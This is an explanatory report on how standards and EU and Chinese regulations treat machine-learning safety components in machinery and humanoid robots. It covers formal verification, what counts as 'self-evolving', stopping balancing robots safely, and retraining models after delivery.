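The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to state and check properties such as the stability of a network's output over a range of inputs. The engineer has to decide how large that range should be.

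According to Fink and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and ISO/IEC 24029 all recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. In the process they describe, a safety engineer identifies a danger, such as overheating, a control engineer turns it into a limit, such as 60°C, and a formal methods specialist writes the limit in a form that a verifier accepts. The three often have to repeat these steps several times because they use different technical languages.

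### Machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to factory machines and robots from 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A camera system that recognises people and stops a robot arm might belong to this category, but the policy that moves the arm would not if a separate conventional system keeps people safe.

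It is unclear whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define the term and that most networks in machines stop learning before delivery. The regulation exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network meets the first condition but arguably not the second. The regulation justifies outside assessment of self-evolving systems by their opacity and dependence on data, which fixed networks share. Including fixed networks therefore seems closer to the regulation's purpose, but manufacturers can't be sure. The European Commission is writing a guide, but in October 2026 the drafting group still had not fully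 approved the text on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The regulation requires that a self-evolving control system not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", a condition that resembles a formal specification. Engineers can express the movement space in coordinates, and a geometric safety filter can enforce it whatever the network commands. The task is much harder to specify formally when the robot takes instructions in ordinary language.

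The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, was also due to apply to machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, a learned safety component has to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

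The 2026 changes also narrow the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a network under a proven supervisor is not a safety component, because its failure alone would not endanger anyone.

### Robots that must balance

Most machine-safety rules assume that a machine is safe once it stops. The Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to end with the power to the actuators cut off, but a humanoid robot without power falls over and could hit someone nearby. The regulation allows an operational stop that keeps the power on. It also requires emergency stops to avoid creating additional risks, but does not specify how a balancing robot can meet that requirement.

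According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing ones leave out robots that balance actively. The standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a review of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published. Manufacturers can still sell such robots in the EU, but they have to show directly that they meet the regulation.

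China has moved faster and relies on measured performance. Its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot must update the data on its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 m/s. Only 29 successful grasps in a row are needed to show a 90% success rate with 95% confidence. The grasping requirement is therefore a test of usefulness, and a robot that meets it may still be too unreliable to work beside people.

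### How the sectors compare

| Sector | May a learned component carry the safety function? | Formal proof | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Yes, if the safety case supports it | Recommended for high-risk functions | Assess the effects and revise the safety case; the authority may have to review the approval |
| Process plants | IEC 61511 makes no provision for it | Recommended in IEC 61508 and the newer AI guidance | Assess the effects and repeat the affected safety work |
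| Machines in the EU | Yes, with outside assessment if it is self-evolving | Not mentioned in the regulation | New assessment if the change is substantial |

No sector requires a formal proof. For ordinary software, IEC 61508 recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, while ISO 26262 recommends it at ASIL C and D. As in aviation, a manufacturer may omit the proof if other evidence is strong enough.

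Model updates are difficult in every sector. For hand-written software, engineers work out which parts a change can affect and retest those parts. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so engineers can't treat any part of it as unaffected. They have to repeat all the network's tests unless they can bound the difference between the old network and the new one.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer's original risk assessment should cover planned software updates. An unplanned change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and therefore requires new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that retrains its robot's policy on its own recordings could therefore become legally responsible for the robot's safety. It would have a good argument that the change was not substantial if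 a separate, proven supervisor kept the robot within its previous movement space.
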